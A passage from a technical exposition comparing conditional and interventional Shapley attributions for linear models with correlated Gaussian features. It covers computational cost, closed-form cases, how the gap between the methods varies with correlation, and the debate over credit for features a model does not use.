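Each column adds up to the corresponding coefficient (1, 2 or 3), so the attributions add up to the prediction for every x. Setting x = (1, 1, 1) gives the earlier results. For x = (1, 0, −1), the attributions are 2.361, −0.056 and −4.306, which add up to the prediction of −2. The interventional attributions for the same x are 1, 0 and −3.

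The matrices Mi depend only on Σ, so they are the same for every individual and for every linear model that uses the same features. A bank that retrains its model every month could keep using them until Σ needs updating. Biccari and colleagues use the same matrices for models with several outputs, replacing β with a table that has one column of coefficients per output.

Goldwasser and Hooker also use the matrix form for nonlinear models. They approximate the model near the individual by a linear one, with the gradient in place of β, and estimate the attributions of both models from the same random sample of coalitions. Since the matrix form provides the linear model's attributions, they can measure the error in its sample estimates and use it to correct the nonlinear model's estimates. In their tests with correlated features, this reduced the variance of the estimates by 51 to 94 percent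 for logistic regression on five data sets. For random forests, which are far from smooth, it worked well on simulated data but had almost no effect on two of the four real data sets.

These derivations require only that the conditional means be linear in the known values, with coefficients Σ_US Σ_SS⁻¹. Goldwasser and Hooker point out that all elliptically symmetric distributions have this property, including the multivariate t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the Gaussian. The conditional variances of a t-distribution depend on the known values, but the conditional covariances change by the same factor, so the ratio b(i|S) stays constant. Goldwasser and Hooker's explanation, that the property holds because conditional variances do not depend on the known values, is therefore too narrow.

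### How the cost grows

Computing the conditional mean for one coalition requires inverting a matrix, which takes on the order of n³ operations. Chen and colleagues therefore estimate that computing attributions for all features takes on the order of n³2ⁿ operations if the program reuses each coalition's results across features. Recomputing them for every feature would take on the order of n⁴2ⁿ⁻¹. For 10 features, n³2ⁿ is about a million, for 20 it is about 8 billion, and for 30 it is about 29 trillion. Once the matrices are computed and β is fixed, an explanation for another individual takes only n² multiplications, or 400 for 20 features.

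Broto and colleagues report similar limits for a closely related calculation that divides the variance of a linear model's output instead of a single prediction. Their R program ran almost instantly for up to 15 features but was not feasible for 30 or more, partly because it must store 2ⁿ values for n features. A version that went through all orderings instead of all coalitions took more than ten minutes for just 10 features, which have 3,628,800 orderings.

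Aanes (2025), in *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer*, raised the limit somewhat. The method regresses the model's predictions on every subset of the features. For a linear model, the fitted value of each regression is exactly the v(S) that the Gaussian formula gives with the sample mean and covariance matrix. Aanes combines the regressions into one very large system of equations instead of fitting them one at a time. Most entries of the system's matrix are zero because the regressions do not affect each other, and standard software solves such systems quickly.

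| Data | Features | Coalitions | Aanes's exact method | shapr, all coalitions | shapr, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 11 | 2,048 | 3.7 seconds | 19 minutes | 17 minutes (used all) |
| Life expectancy | 16 | 65,536 | 1.1 minutes | 131 minutes | 16 minutes (used 2,744) |
| Simulated Gaussian | 21 | 2,097,152 | 2.2 minutes | not run | 6.5 seconds (used 200) |

The method in the last column adds randomly chosen coalitions until the estimates are stable. On the simulated data, where all correlations were between 0.2 and 0.3, 200 coalitions were enough for a median error below 0.0001. On the life expectancy data, the median error was 0.038 years even with 2,744 coalitions. Aanes's method is much faster than fitting the regressions separately, but it still needs memory for every coalition, and a computer with 64 GB ran out of memory with more than about 21 features.

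Other recent work has not removed the factor 2ⁿ either. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses pretrained neural networks to estimate each v(S), but its experiments cover only data sets small enough that every coalition can be evaluated.

For some distributions, there is probably no fast exact method for computing conditional attributions. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) studies models whose features take finitely many values. For linear regression, it lists interventional attributions as computable in polynomial time under every distribution it considers. Conditional attributions are also computable in polynomial time if the features are independent, but they are NP-hard if one conditions on the rows of a data set that match the known values. A polynomial-time algorithm for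 that case would give one for every problem in the class NP. For hidden Markov models, in which unobserved states link the features, conditional attributions are #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to problems in NP. These results do not cover Gaussian features, for which each v(S) is easy to compute and only the number of coalitions causes difficulty, so a shortcut for general covariance matrices might still exist.

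A similar problem does have such a shortcut. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (2016) defines the value of a coalition as the variance of the sum of its members. The Shapley value of member i is then its covariance with the total, a sum of n known covariances. The conditional value function is harder because it contains the inverse of Σ_SS, which changes in a complicated way whenever a feature joins the coalition.

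When n is too large for the exact calculation, one can average over a random sample of orderings. Chen and colleagues average the matrices rather than each individual's attributions, so the same sample can be used for everyone. The number of orderings needed depends on the correlations, but each one takes little computation. With the features arranged in the sampled order, the covariance matrix is factored as Σ = LLᵀ, where L has zeros above the diagonal (the Cholesky decomposition). The marginal contribution of the k-th feature is then the k-th entry of Lᵀβ times the k-th entry of L⁻¹(x − μ). In the example, the ordering 1, 2, 3 gives 3.5, 1.5 and 1, which matches the table of marginal contributions. The contributions in every ordering add up to the full difference between the individual's prediction and the average prediction, so the sampled attributions do as well.

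### Independent blocks of features

The exact calculation takes much less computing if the features form blocks that are independent of each other. The value function is then a sum with one term per block, so a feature's marginal contribution depends only on which members of its own block are known. One can therefore treat each block as a separate, smaller model.

Chen and colleagues' simulation includes a case like this, in which only features 2 and 3 are correlated. Feature 1 forms its own block, so it receives its interventional attribution of 1. If the correlation between features 2 and 3 is 0.5, the formula for two features gives 2 + 0.25 × (3 − 2) = 2.25 for feature 2 and 3 − 0.25 = 2.75 for feature 3.

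The number of coalitions falls from 2ⁿ to the sum of 2^(block size) over the blocks. Broto and colleagues used this in a nuclear safety study with twelve Gaussian inputs in two independent groups of six, where they needed 2⁶ + 2⁶ = 128 conditional variances instead of 4,096. Their study again divided variance, but the saving is the same for single predictions. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* describes the general principle, which holds for any value function that splits into parts. If block size is capped, the number of coalitions grows only in proportion to the number of blocks.

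Two features belong to the same block if a chain of nonzero covariances connects them, even if they are uncorrelated with each other. Suppose feature 2 is correlated with features 1 and 3, which are uncorrelated with each other. Among individuals with the same x2, features 1 and 3 are correlated, so they have to stay in the same block. In real data, sample covariances are almost never exactly zero, so the analyst has to decide which ones to treat as zero.

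If there are no independent blocks, treating several features as one still reduces the number of coalitions. van de Wiel and colleagues do this with gene expression data, where a patient has far too many measurements to attribute the prediction to each. However, a group's attribution is generally not the sum of its members' separate attributions. In the example with all correlations equal to 0.5, features 2 and 3 receive 4.417 in total when treated separately. As a group, they add 5.667 if they join first and 6 − 3.5 = 2.5 if they join after feature 1, so they receive the average, 4.083. The interventional attribution is 5 in both cases.

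### Equal correlations

The work also shrinks if every pair of features has the same correlation ρ. Suppose s standardised features are known. By symmetry, all of them have the same coefficient c in the prediction of an unknown feature j. The prediction error must be uncorrelated with each known feature, which requires ρ = c(1 + (s − 1)ρ). Therefore

E[Xj | xS] = ρ/(1 + (s − 1)ρ) × (sum of the s known values)

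and no matrix inverse is necessary. For ρ = 0.5, the coefficient is 1/(s + 1), which gives the 1/2 and 1/3 used above. The correlation must be greater than −1/(n − 1), because n features cannot all be more negatively correlated than that.

The coefficient, which we can now write as c_s, depends only on the size of the coalition. One can therefore average over all coalitions of the same size without listing them. For feature i, let B be the sum of the other features' coefficients, T the sum of their values, and P the sum of their products βjxj. Then

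φi = βixi + g·xiB − h·βiT − k·(BT − P)

where

g = ∑ c_s(n − s) / (n(n − 1)), summed over s from 1 to n − 1

h = ∑ c_s s / (n(n − 1)), summed over s from 1 to n − 1

k = (g − h)/(n − 2)

With two features, g and h both equal ρ/2 and the last term disappears, since BT = P. This leaves the formula from the previous section. With three features and ρ = 0.5, g is 0.222, h is 0.194 and k is 0.028, the same numbers as in the matrix M1. For feature 1, B = 5, T = 2 and P = 5, so

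φ1 = 1 + 0.222 × 5 − 0.194 × 2 − 0.028 × 5 = 1.583

For 30 features, this replaces more than a billion coalitions with two sums of 29 terms. Suppose all 30 coefficients are 1, all correlations are 0.5, and an individual is 1 standard deviation above average on feature 1 and average on the others. Then g is 0.0734, and feature 1 receives 1 + 0.0734 × 29 = 3.13, although the prediction is 1 above average. Each of the other 29 features receives −0.0734, because its value is lower than expected given feature 1.

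## How the gap between the two attributions changes with correlation

For two standardised features, the conditional attribution of feature 1 minus its interventional attribution is

gap = (ρ/2)(β2x1 − β1x2)

Feature 2 has the same gap with the opposite sign. For any one person, the gap is proportional to the correlation. For the second bank's applicant, with β = (2, 1) and x = (1, 2), the gap for income is −1.5ρ, which is −0.45 at ρ = 0.3, −0.9 at ρ = 0.6 and −1.35 at ρ = 0.9.

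The correlation also determines which applicants the bank sees, so a higher correlation doesn't always make the two methods disagree more in practice. At ρ = 0.6, someone with an income of 1 has an expected postcode index of 0.6, and an index of 2 is 1.75 standard deviations above that. At ρ = 0.99, the same index would be about 7 standard deviations above its expected value, so the bank would almost never see such an applicant. The disagreement across a population depends on both effects, and for some coefficients it shrinks as the correlation approaches 1.

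### The typical gap for two features

Over the whole population, the gap has mean 0, because both features do. Its variance is ρ²/4 times the variance of β2X1 − β1X2. Each feature has variance 1 and their covariance is ρ, so

variance of the gap = (ρ²/4)(β1² + β2² − 2ρβ1β2)

The square root of this variance is the root-mean-square gap, called the typical gap below. The gap is a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian features, so it is also Gaussian, and its average absolute value is about 0.80 times the typical gap.

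For the second bank at ρ = 0.6, the variance is 0.09 × (5 − 2.4) = 0.234 and the typical gap is 0.48. The applicant's gap of 0.9 points is almost twice that.

The factor ρ²/4 always grows with the correlation. The bracket grows with ρ if the coefficients have opposite signs, shrinks if they have the same sign, and stays constant if one of them is zero. The table shows the typical gap for one example of each case.

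| ρ | One zero: β = (1, 0) | Equal: β = (1, 1) | Opposite: β = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

If β2 = 0, the typical gap is |ρβ1|/2, which grows linearly with |ρ|. The conditional attribution gives feature 2 a credit of ρβ1x2/2, although the model doesn't use it, and reduces feature 1's credit by the same amount. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) includes a simulation of this case with f(x) = x1 and ρ = 0.85. For more than 30 percent of the 500 sampled points, the conditional attribution of the unused feature was larger in absolute value than that of the used one.

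The attributions are x1 − ρx2/2 and ρx2/2. The second is larger in absolute value when ρx2 has the same sign as x1 and is further from zero than x1. For Gaussian features, this happens with probability arcsin(ρ)/π, with the angle in radians. The probability is 20 percent at ρ = 0.6 and 32 percent at ρ = 0.85, and it approaches 50 percent as ρ approaches 1.

If both coefficients are β, the gap is (ρβ/2)(x1 − x2) and its variance is β²ρ²(1 − ρ)/2. As the correlation rises from 0 to 1, the gap for any given difference between x1 and x2 grows, but large differences become rarer. The standard deviation of the gap peaks at ρ = 2/3, where it is about 0.27β, and returns to zero at ρ = 1.

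If the coefficients are opposite, β and −β, the gap is −(ρβ/2)(x1 + x2) and its variance is β²ρ²(1 + ρ)/2. Of the three examples, this is the one where the gap grows fastest with ρ. Predictions get closer to the average as ρ rises, because the model computes β(x1 − x2) and the two features become nearly the same. With β = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a typical prediction is only 0.45 away from the average, while each interventional attribution is typically 1 and the gap is typically 0.88. The interventional method assigns two large amounts that almost cancel, while the conditional method assigns two small ones.

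Most models fall between these examples. Setting the derivative of the variance to zero shows that the typical gap peaks at

ρ = (β1² + β2²)/(3β1β2)

For positive correlations, the typical gap peaks at a correlation below 1 only if the coefficients have the same sign and the larger one is less than about 2.62 times the smaller one. Otherwise it grows all the way to ρ = 1. The second bank's coefficients, 2 and 1, meet this condition, and its typical gap peaks at 0.54 when ρ = 0.83, then falls to 0.5 at ρ = 1. For features that are not standardised, the condition applies to each coefficient multiplied by its feature's standard deviation.

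The same formula covers negative correlations, because replacing x2 with −x2 reverses the signs of both β2 and ρ but leaves every prediction and attribution unchanged. Equal coefficients at ρ = −0.6 therefore produce the same typical gap, 0.54, as opposite coefficients at ρ = 0.6.

### Three features with coefficients 1, 2 and 3

The previous section worked through both correlation patterns in Chen and colleagues' simulation at ρ = 0.5, with β = (1, 2, 3) and x = (1, 1, 1). Both patterns have simple formulas for any ρ.

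If only features 2 and 3 are correlated, the conditional attributions are

(1, 2 + ρ/2, 3 − ρ/2)

If all three correlations equal ρ, the formula for equal correlations reduces to

φi = βi + κ(2 − βi), where κ = ρ(3 + ρ)/(2(1 + ρ))

The number 2 is the average of the three coefficients, and κ is the fraction of the way each attribution has moved from its own coefficient towards that average. κ rises quickly at first, to 0.38 at ρ = 0.3 and 0.58 at ρ = 0.5, and reaches 1 at ρ = 1.

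| ρ | Attributions, only 2 and 3 correlated | Attributions, all correlated | Typical gaps over the population, all correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.3 | 1, 2.15, 2.85 | 1.381, 2, 2.619 | 0.64, 0.57, 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 1, 2.3, 2.7 | 1.675, 2, 2.325 | 1.02, 0.81, 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 1, 2.45, 2.55 | 1.924, 2, 2.076 | 1.08, 0.59, 1.05 |
| 1 | 1, 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 0, 1 |

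Chen and colleagues chose an individual whose three feature values are equal, which makes the movement towards the average easy to see but hides much of the gap between the two attributions. Feature 2 has no gap at any correlation for this individual, but its typical gap over the population reaches about 0.8. That gap returns to zero at ρ = 1 because feature 2's coefficient equals the average of the three coefficients.

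The last column comes from the matrix form. If Ei is the matrix with a 1 in row i and column i and zeros elsewhere, the gap of feature i is βᵀ(Mi(Σ) − Ei)(x − μ), where Mi(Σ) is Biccari and colleagues' matrix for that feature. Its variance is therefore

βᵀ(Mi(Σ) − Ei) Σ (Mi(Σ) − Ei)ᵀβ

This holds for any number of features and any covariance matrix, so a program that already computes the attributions can report the typical gap between the two methods with one more line of code.

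If all the correlations are small, one can estimate the gap without any matrices. A known feature k then shifts the expected value of an unknown feature j by about ρjk xk, whatever else is known, so the gap of feature i is roughly the sum of its two-feature gaps with each of the others:

gap of feature i ≈ ½ ∑ ρij(βjxi − βixj), summed over the other features j

For the individual above, this estimate gives feature 1 a gap of 1.5ρ when all correlations are equal. The estimate is close to the exact gap at ρ = 0.1 (0.15 compared with 0.141) but much too large at ρ = 0.9 (1.35 compared with 0.924), so it is useful only for weak correlations.

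Chen and colleagues also found that estimates from random samples of coalitions converge more slowly when the correlation is higher, because the marginal contributions vary more across orderings. At ρ = 0, feature 1 adds 1 point in every ordering, so a single ordering is enough. As ρ approaches 1, it adds 6 points if it comes first and nothing otherwise. The standard deviation of its contribution across orderings is 0 at ρ = 0, 1.38 at ρ = 0.5 and 2.83 at ρ = 1. With 100 random orderings, the standard error at ρ = 1 would still be 0.28.

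The gap can be larger when both the correlations and the coefficients are unequal. van de Wiel and colleagues give formulas for a gene variable and a disease variable whose correlation is γ, plus a third variable that has correlation ρ with both. In their plots, γ is 0.8 and the coefficients are 1, 1 and 5, so the prediction depends mostly on the third variable. As ρ increases, the gene's conditional attribution rises more steeply with the gene's value. According to their formula, the average increase per unit is 1.08 at ρ = 0 and 2.05 at ρ = 0.6, while the interventional attribution always increases by 1. The gene gains much more credit for predicting the third variable, whose coefficient is five times its own, than it loses in return.

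### When features become copies

Suppose n standardised features become copies of each other, so that all of them have the same value z. Once one feature is known, the rest are known as well, and v(S) equals the full prediction for every coalition except the empty one. Whichever feature comes first receives the whole difference from the average prediction, and the others receive nothing. Each feature comes first in 1/n of the orderings, so its conditional attribution is

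φi = z(β1 + β2 + … + βn)/n

When the features are copies of one another, the conditional attribution depends on the coefficients only through their sum. The interventional attribution of copy i is still βᵢz, which depends on how the model divides that sum among the copies.

Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) study this difference in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*. In one of their examples, two features are noisy copies of the same hidden variable, a third is independent of them, and the model is

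f(x) = (1 + α)x1 + (1 − α)x2 + x3

with α anywhere between 0 and 1. When the noise is small, all these models make nearly the same predictions on real data. The interventional attributions of the first two features are (1 + α)x1 and (1 − α)x2, whereas the conditional ones are close to x1 and x2 for every α.

For example, suppose the first two features are standardised with ρ = 0.99, and a person has x1 = x2 = 1. The coefficients are (1, 1) when α = 0 and (2, 0) when α = 1.

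| Coefficients of features 1 and 2 | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| (2, 0) | 2, 0 | 1.01, 0.99 |

The predictions of these two models typically differ by only 0.14. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that switching models never changes the conditional attributions by more than it changes the predictions, when both changes are measured by their root-mean-square size over the population and the attribution changes are combined across all features. Interventional attributions have no similar limit. In this example, the combined change is 0.10 for the conditional attributions and 1.41 for the interventional ones. In another of their examples, two nearly identical features have opposite coefficients that grow as the features become more alike. The predictions shrink towards zero while the interventional attributions grow without bound.

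This matters most when the data do not determine the coefficients well. For example, consider a linear regression fitted to N = 1,000 cases, with two standardised features, correlation ρ = 0.99, true coefficients (1, 1) and noise with standard deviation σ = 1. The standard error of each coefficient is σ/√(N(1 − ρ²)), or about 0.22, while the standard error of their sum is only 0.03. One sample might easily give coefficients of about (1.2, 0.8) and another (0.8, 1.2). The typical gap is 0.07 for the true coefficients but 0.21 for either of these fits, so most of the gap in the fitted models comes from sampling error. Miroshnikov and colleagues, who worked at the lender Discover Financial Services, raise this as a practical problem for companies that retrain their models periodically, since US law requires lenders to explain why they refused credit.

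The fitting method also affects how weight is divided among correlated features. Chen and colleagues point out that the Lasso, which penalises the absolute values of the coefficients, tends to pick a few features from a correlated group, while the Elastic Net, which also penalises their squares, spreads the weight among them. For two exact copies with a combined coefficient of 2, the Lasso's penalty is the same for (1, 1) as for (2, 0), but the Elastic Net's is lower for (1, 1) because the sum of squares is 2 rather than 4. With equal coefficients, the typical gap goes to zero as the features become copies. An analyst can therefore bring the two attributions together by changing only how the model is fitted.

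The interventional attributions arguably ought to change, since (1, 1) and (2, 0) are different models. If x1 changes by one unit and x2 stays fixed, the first model's prediction changes by 1 and the second's by 2. Their predictions look alike only because real cases with very different values of x1 and x2 are rare. If the two features are drawn independently, the predictions typically differ by 1.41, as much as the interventional attributions do. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove more generally that models must have similar interventional attributions if they nearly agree both on real inputs and on inputs mixed in this way. Whether interventional attributions count as unstable therefore depends on whether one cares about inputs that almost never occur in real data.

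### The gap as an estimation error

In the experiment by Aas and colleagues mentioned in the first section, the method that assumes independence had a larger average error than all the others once the correlation exceeded 0.05. They varied the correlation between the three equally correlated, standardised features from 0 to 0.98, generated outcomes as x1 + x2 + x3 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and fitted a linear regression to 2,000 cases. They then explained 100 new predictions. They ran this procedure ten times, with new data each time, and averaged each method's absolute errors over features and predictions.

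The independence method estimates the interventional attributions, so its error equals the gap between the two attributions, apart from sampling noise. The method that assumed Gaussian features was generally the most accurate.

With three coefficients of 1, the gap of feature i is g(2xi − xj − xk), where xj and xk are the other two values and g = ρ(3 + 2ρ)/(6(1 + ρ)). The expression in brackets has variance 6(1 − ρ), so the mean absolute gap is

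0.80 × g × √(6(1 − ρ))

| ρ | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute gap | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The independence method's error should therefore rise to a peak of about 0.33 near ρ = 0.65 and then fall by two thirds. Aas and colleagues describe the ranking of the methods in words and plot the errors, so readers can check this prediction against the plot. The calculation assumes fitted coefficients of exactly 1. This is reasonable because the noise was so small that each coefficient's standard error is only about 0.013 even at ρ = 0.98.

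The calculation also helps explain the ranking. All the methods average over up to 1,000 samples, and the average of 1,000 independent draws with a standard deviation of 1 has a standard error of 0.03. At ρ = 0.05, the gap is already larger than that. At ρ = 0.98, the gap is smaller, but so is the noise in the Gaussian method. Given a known feature, an unknown one then has a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the average of 1,000 conditional draws has a standard error of only 0.006. The independence method can therefore remain the least accurate even as its error falls.

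The fall depends on the equal coefficients. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) repeats the test with eight Gaussian features, four with positive coefficients and four with negative, ranging from −0.8 to 1. Features i and j have correlation ρ^|i−j|. In the linear experiment, the independence method was close to the best at ρ = 0 but among the least accurate at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The most accurate method at those three values fitted a separate linear regression for each coalition, which is the correct form for a linear model with Gaussian features.

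If ρ approached 1 in that experiment, the eight features would become copies of one another, with a shared value z. Their true coefficients add up to −0.6, so each conditional attribution would approach −0.6z/8 = −0.075z, while the interventional attributions would stay at βᵢz. The mean absolute gap would approach 0.52, whereas it would approach zero in the experiment with three equal coefficients.

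## Why a feature with a zero coefficient receives conditional credit

If a model multiplies a feature by zero, its output is the same whatever value that feature takes. The feature's interventional attribution is therefore always zero, but its conditional attribution usually is not. Setting β2 = 0 in the formulas for two standardised features gives

φ1 = β1x1 − (ρ/2)β1x2

φ2 = (ρ/2)β1x2

Suppose a bank's model is f(x) = 2x1, where x1 is income. The explanation also includes a postcode index, x2, which has a correlation of 0.8 with income. An applicant has an average income and lives in an area 1 standard deviation above average, so x = (0, 1). The applicant's score is 0, the average. The conditional method nevertheless assigns +0.8 to the postcode and −0.8 to income.

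| Ordering | Income adds | Postcode adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Postcode first | −1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Average | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Someone who knows only the postcode expects an income of 0.8 and a score of 1.6. Learning that the income is average returns the expected score to 0. Someone who learns the income first already knows the score, so learning the postcode doesn't change the expected score.

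### Omitted variables

The same effect appears in regression. If the bank regressed its applicants' scores on the postcode index alone, the slope would be 1.6, because applicants from more expensive areas tend to have higher incomes. If it added income, the slope for the postcode would drop to 0 and the slope for income would be 2. The difference between the two postcode slopes is the omitted-variable bias mentioned earlier. It equals the omitted variable's coefficient (2) times the slope from regressing that variable on the included one (0.8).

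The conditional attribution of the postcode is the average of the two slopes, 1.6 and 0, multiplied by x2. The slope of 1.6 correctly describes how scores differ between areas, and is biased only as an estimate of the postcode's effect in the full model.

With more features, each marginal contribution is still a regression slope times the unexpected part of the feature's value. For an unused feature, the slope comes entirely from used features that are still unknown, so it is zero once all the used features are known. If the model uses m features, an unused feature comes after all of them in 1/(m + 1) of the orderings and can receive credit in the rest. That is half of the orderings if the model uses one feature, and 90 percent if it uses nine.

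Other unused features can also make it redundant. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, describe a chain in which X2 is X1 plus noise, X3 is X2 plus noise, and the target is X3 plus noise. X1 is useless for predicting the target once X3 is known, but it still receives a nonzero Shapley value. They make this point about Shapley values of predictive accuracy, and the calculation for a single prediction is short. Let f(x) = x3, and let all the variables be Gaussian with mean 0. X1 changes the expected prediction only if it comes before both X2 and X3, which happens in a third of the orderings. The attributions are

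φ1 = x1/3

φ2 = x2/2 − x1/6

φ3 = x3 − x2/2 − x1/6

If all three values are 1, the feature the model uses receives only a third of the prediction, the same share as X1, which is two steps away from it.

### When the credit vanishes

With two features, the unused feature x2 receives zero credit for every individual only if ρ = 0 or the model uses neither feature. Otherwise, it receives zero credit only for individuals with x2 = 0.

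With more features, a single person's marginal contributions can also cancel, as Raskutti and colleagues point out for a related kind of Shapley value, but they can't cancel for everyone. Over the population, the covariance between a feature's conditional attribution and the prediction equals the weighted average of the variances of its marginal contributions. If the attribution is zero for every individual, this covariance is zero, so each of those variances must be zero too.

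For Gaussian features with an invertible covariance matrix, an unused feature therefore receives zero credit for every individual if and only if no chain of nonzero covariances connects it to a feature that the model uses. Without such a chain, the unused feature belongs to a block that is independent of the features the model uses, so knowing its value never changes the expected prediction. If there is a chain, knowing the unused feature's value changes the expected prediction for at least one coalition.

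An unused feature can receive credit even if it is uncorrelated with every feature the model uses. Suppose the bank's explanation also lists the general price level of the applicant's region, x3, which is uncorrelated with income. The postcode index has a correlation of 0.6 with both, and the model is still f(x) = 2x1. On its own, the regional price level carries no information about income. But if a house price is average in an expensive region, the area is probably a modest one, and the applicant's expected income is lower. With x2 = 0 and x3 = 1, the expected score falls by 1.125 when the price level is added to the postcode index alone. This change has a weight of 1/6, and the price level's other contributions are zero, so it receives −0.19.

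*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) gives a stricter condition for a related Shapley value based on predictive performance, namely that a feature receives zero importance only if it is independent of the target and of all other features. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because two irrelevant features that are correlated only with each other both receive zero.

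### Credit depends on which features are listed

An analyst can add any number of unused features to the explanation without changing the model's predictions or the interventional attributions, but the conditional attributions will change.

In the extreme case, a model uses only one feature, but its inputs also include k perfect copies of that feature. Perfect copies always receive equal conditional attributions, so each of the k + 1 features receives 1/(k + 1) of the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) traces this kind of equal division to the Symmetry axiom, which gives the same credit to features that are equally informative about the prediction.

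The dilution is nearly as strong when the copies are imperfect. The table shows the used feature's share of the prediction when all features are standardised, every pair has the same correlation, and the individual has the same value for every feature. The figures for a correlation of 0.8 come from the formula for equal correlations.

| Unused features listed | Used feature's share, ρ = 0.8 | Used feature's share, perfect copies |
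|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 44% | 33% |
| 3 | 35% | 25% |
| 10 | 15% | 9% |

Chen and colleagues demonstrated the effect on data from NHANES, a US health survey. Using 25,535 people surveyed between 1999 and 2014, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They deliberately left out body mass index (BMI). On test data the model had an AUC of 0.772, meaning it gave a person who died a higher predicted risk than one who survived about 77 percent of the time.

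Chen and colleagues then explained the model in three ways. The interventional attributions followed the coefficients and gave BMI no credit. The conditional attributions for the four features the model uses differed only slightly from these, because the features are correlated. When Chen and colleagues added BMI to the features being explained, it received conditional credit and the other features became relatively less important. They don't say which features lost the most credit, but waist circumference is a likely candidate because it measures something similar to BMI.

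The attributions must add up to the same total, so any credit BMI receives must be offset by changes in the others. For some individuals, this can move another feature's attribution away from zero. In the bank example, listing the postcode changes the applicant's income attribution from 0 to −0.8. Over the whole population, however, the root-mean-square income attribution falls from 2 to 1.44.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, turned this dependence into an objection. They consider a model with features A, B and C, where C always equals B. Because B and C are equally informative, each conditional attribution reduces to two marginal contributions:

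φA = ⅓(A's contribution when it joins first) + ⅔(A's contribution after B)

φB = φC = ⅓(B's contribution when it joins first) + ⅙(B's contribution after A)

If the analyst lists only A and B, all of these weights become ½. Listing C therefore changes A's attribution, and the combined attribution of B and C generally differs from what B receives when C is not listed.

For the second bank's applicant, the model is f(x) = 2x1 + x2, the correlation is 0.6 and x = (1, 2). With two features, income receives 1.1 and the postcode index 2.9. Suppose the data also contain a second version of the index, with the same house prices in another currency. Income adds 2.6 if it comes first and −0.4 if it comes after either version of the index, so it receives 2.6/3 − 0.8/3 = 0.6. Each version of the index receives 4.4/3 + 1.4/6 = 1.7.

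| Features listed | Income | Postcode index | Copy of the index | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.1 | 2.9 | – | 4 |
| Three | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 4 |

Listing the same information twice almost halves income's attribution. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a sensitive feature that is perfectly correlated with an innocuous one. Two auditors of the same model could report different attributions for the sensitive feature just because only one of them listed the innocuous one.

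An analyst can prevent this by treating the two versions of the index as a single feature, which restores the attributions of 1.1 and 2.9. This works well for exact duplicates, but if two features have a correlation of 0.8, the analyst has to decide whether they are one feature or two, and neither the model nor the covariance matrix settles that. *Asymmetric Shapley values* proposes using causal knowledge instead. If B determines C, the method averages only over orderings in which B precedes C, so C receives nothing. If the three remaining orderings count equally, income still receives 0.6, because it comes first in only one of them, and the original index receives 3.4. This contradicts Kumar and colleagues, who write that the other attributions are then the same as if C were not listed. They also object that the results depend heavily on how much the analyst knows about the causes.

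### The Dummy axiom

Two 2019 papers, independently of the NHANES example, treated credit for unused features as a defect. Janzing and colleagues considered the model f(x) = x1 with two binary features that are always equal, each equal to 1 half the time. When both features are 1, the prediction is ½ above average, and the conditional method gives ¼ to each. They called this a failure of "Sensitivity", their name for the requirement that a feature receives zero credit if f does not depend on it.

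Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, called the same requirement the Dummy axiom. A feature i is a dummy if f(xi, x_rest) = f(xi′, x_rest) for any two values xi and xi′ and any values of the other features. An attribution method satisfies the axiom if it gives every dummy zero attribution. They were particularly worried about fairness checks. If a company must keep a feature out of its model and does so, a nonzero attribution could still lead an auditor to conclude that the model uses it.

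Sundararajan and Najmi also tested this on data from 442 diabetes patients. A Lasso regression predicted disease progression from ten features and gave seven of them a coefficient of zero, yet all seven received nonzero conditional attributions. Correlation is only part of the reason. They estimated v(S) by averaging the predictions for patients who matched the explained patient on the features in S. If a patient's values are all unique, no one else matches on any feature, and v(S) equals the patient's own prediction for every coalition except the empty one. Each of the ten features then receives a tenth of the difference between that prediction and the average prediction, even if the features are all independent. Sundararajan and Najmi described this problem and tried looser matching, which changed the attributions considerably. The Gaussian formula avoids the problem, so its credit for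 unused features comes only from the covariance matrix.

The main reply to both papers is that Shapley's own axioms concern the value function v. In the bank example, v(∅) = 0 and v(2) = 1.6, so the postcode is not a null player, and the null-player axiom does not require it to receive zero. Chen and colleagues make this point and add that Dummy is a new axiom that is not always desirable.

Both 2019 papers accept the mathematics. Sundararajan and Najmi write that "there are two functions at work here", f and v, and that Shapley's axioms still hold for v, but they object that the axioms have no natural interpretation for v. Janzing and colleagues likewise accept that the conditional attributions satisfy Sensitivity for v, but say that the relevant property is sensitivity for f. The disagreement is therefore about what an attribution should describe, which Shapley's uniqueness theorem can't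 resolve because it takes v as given.

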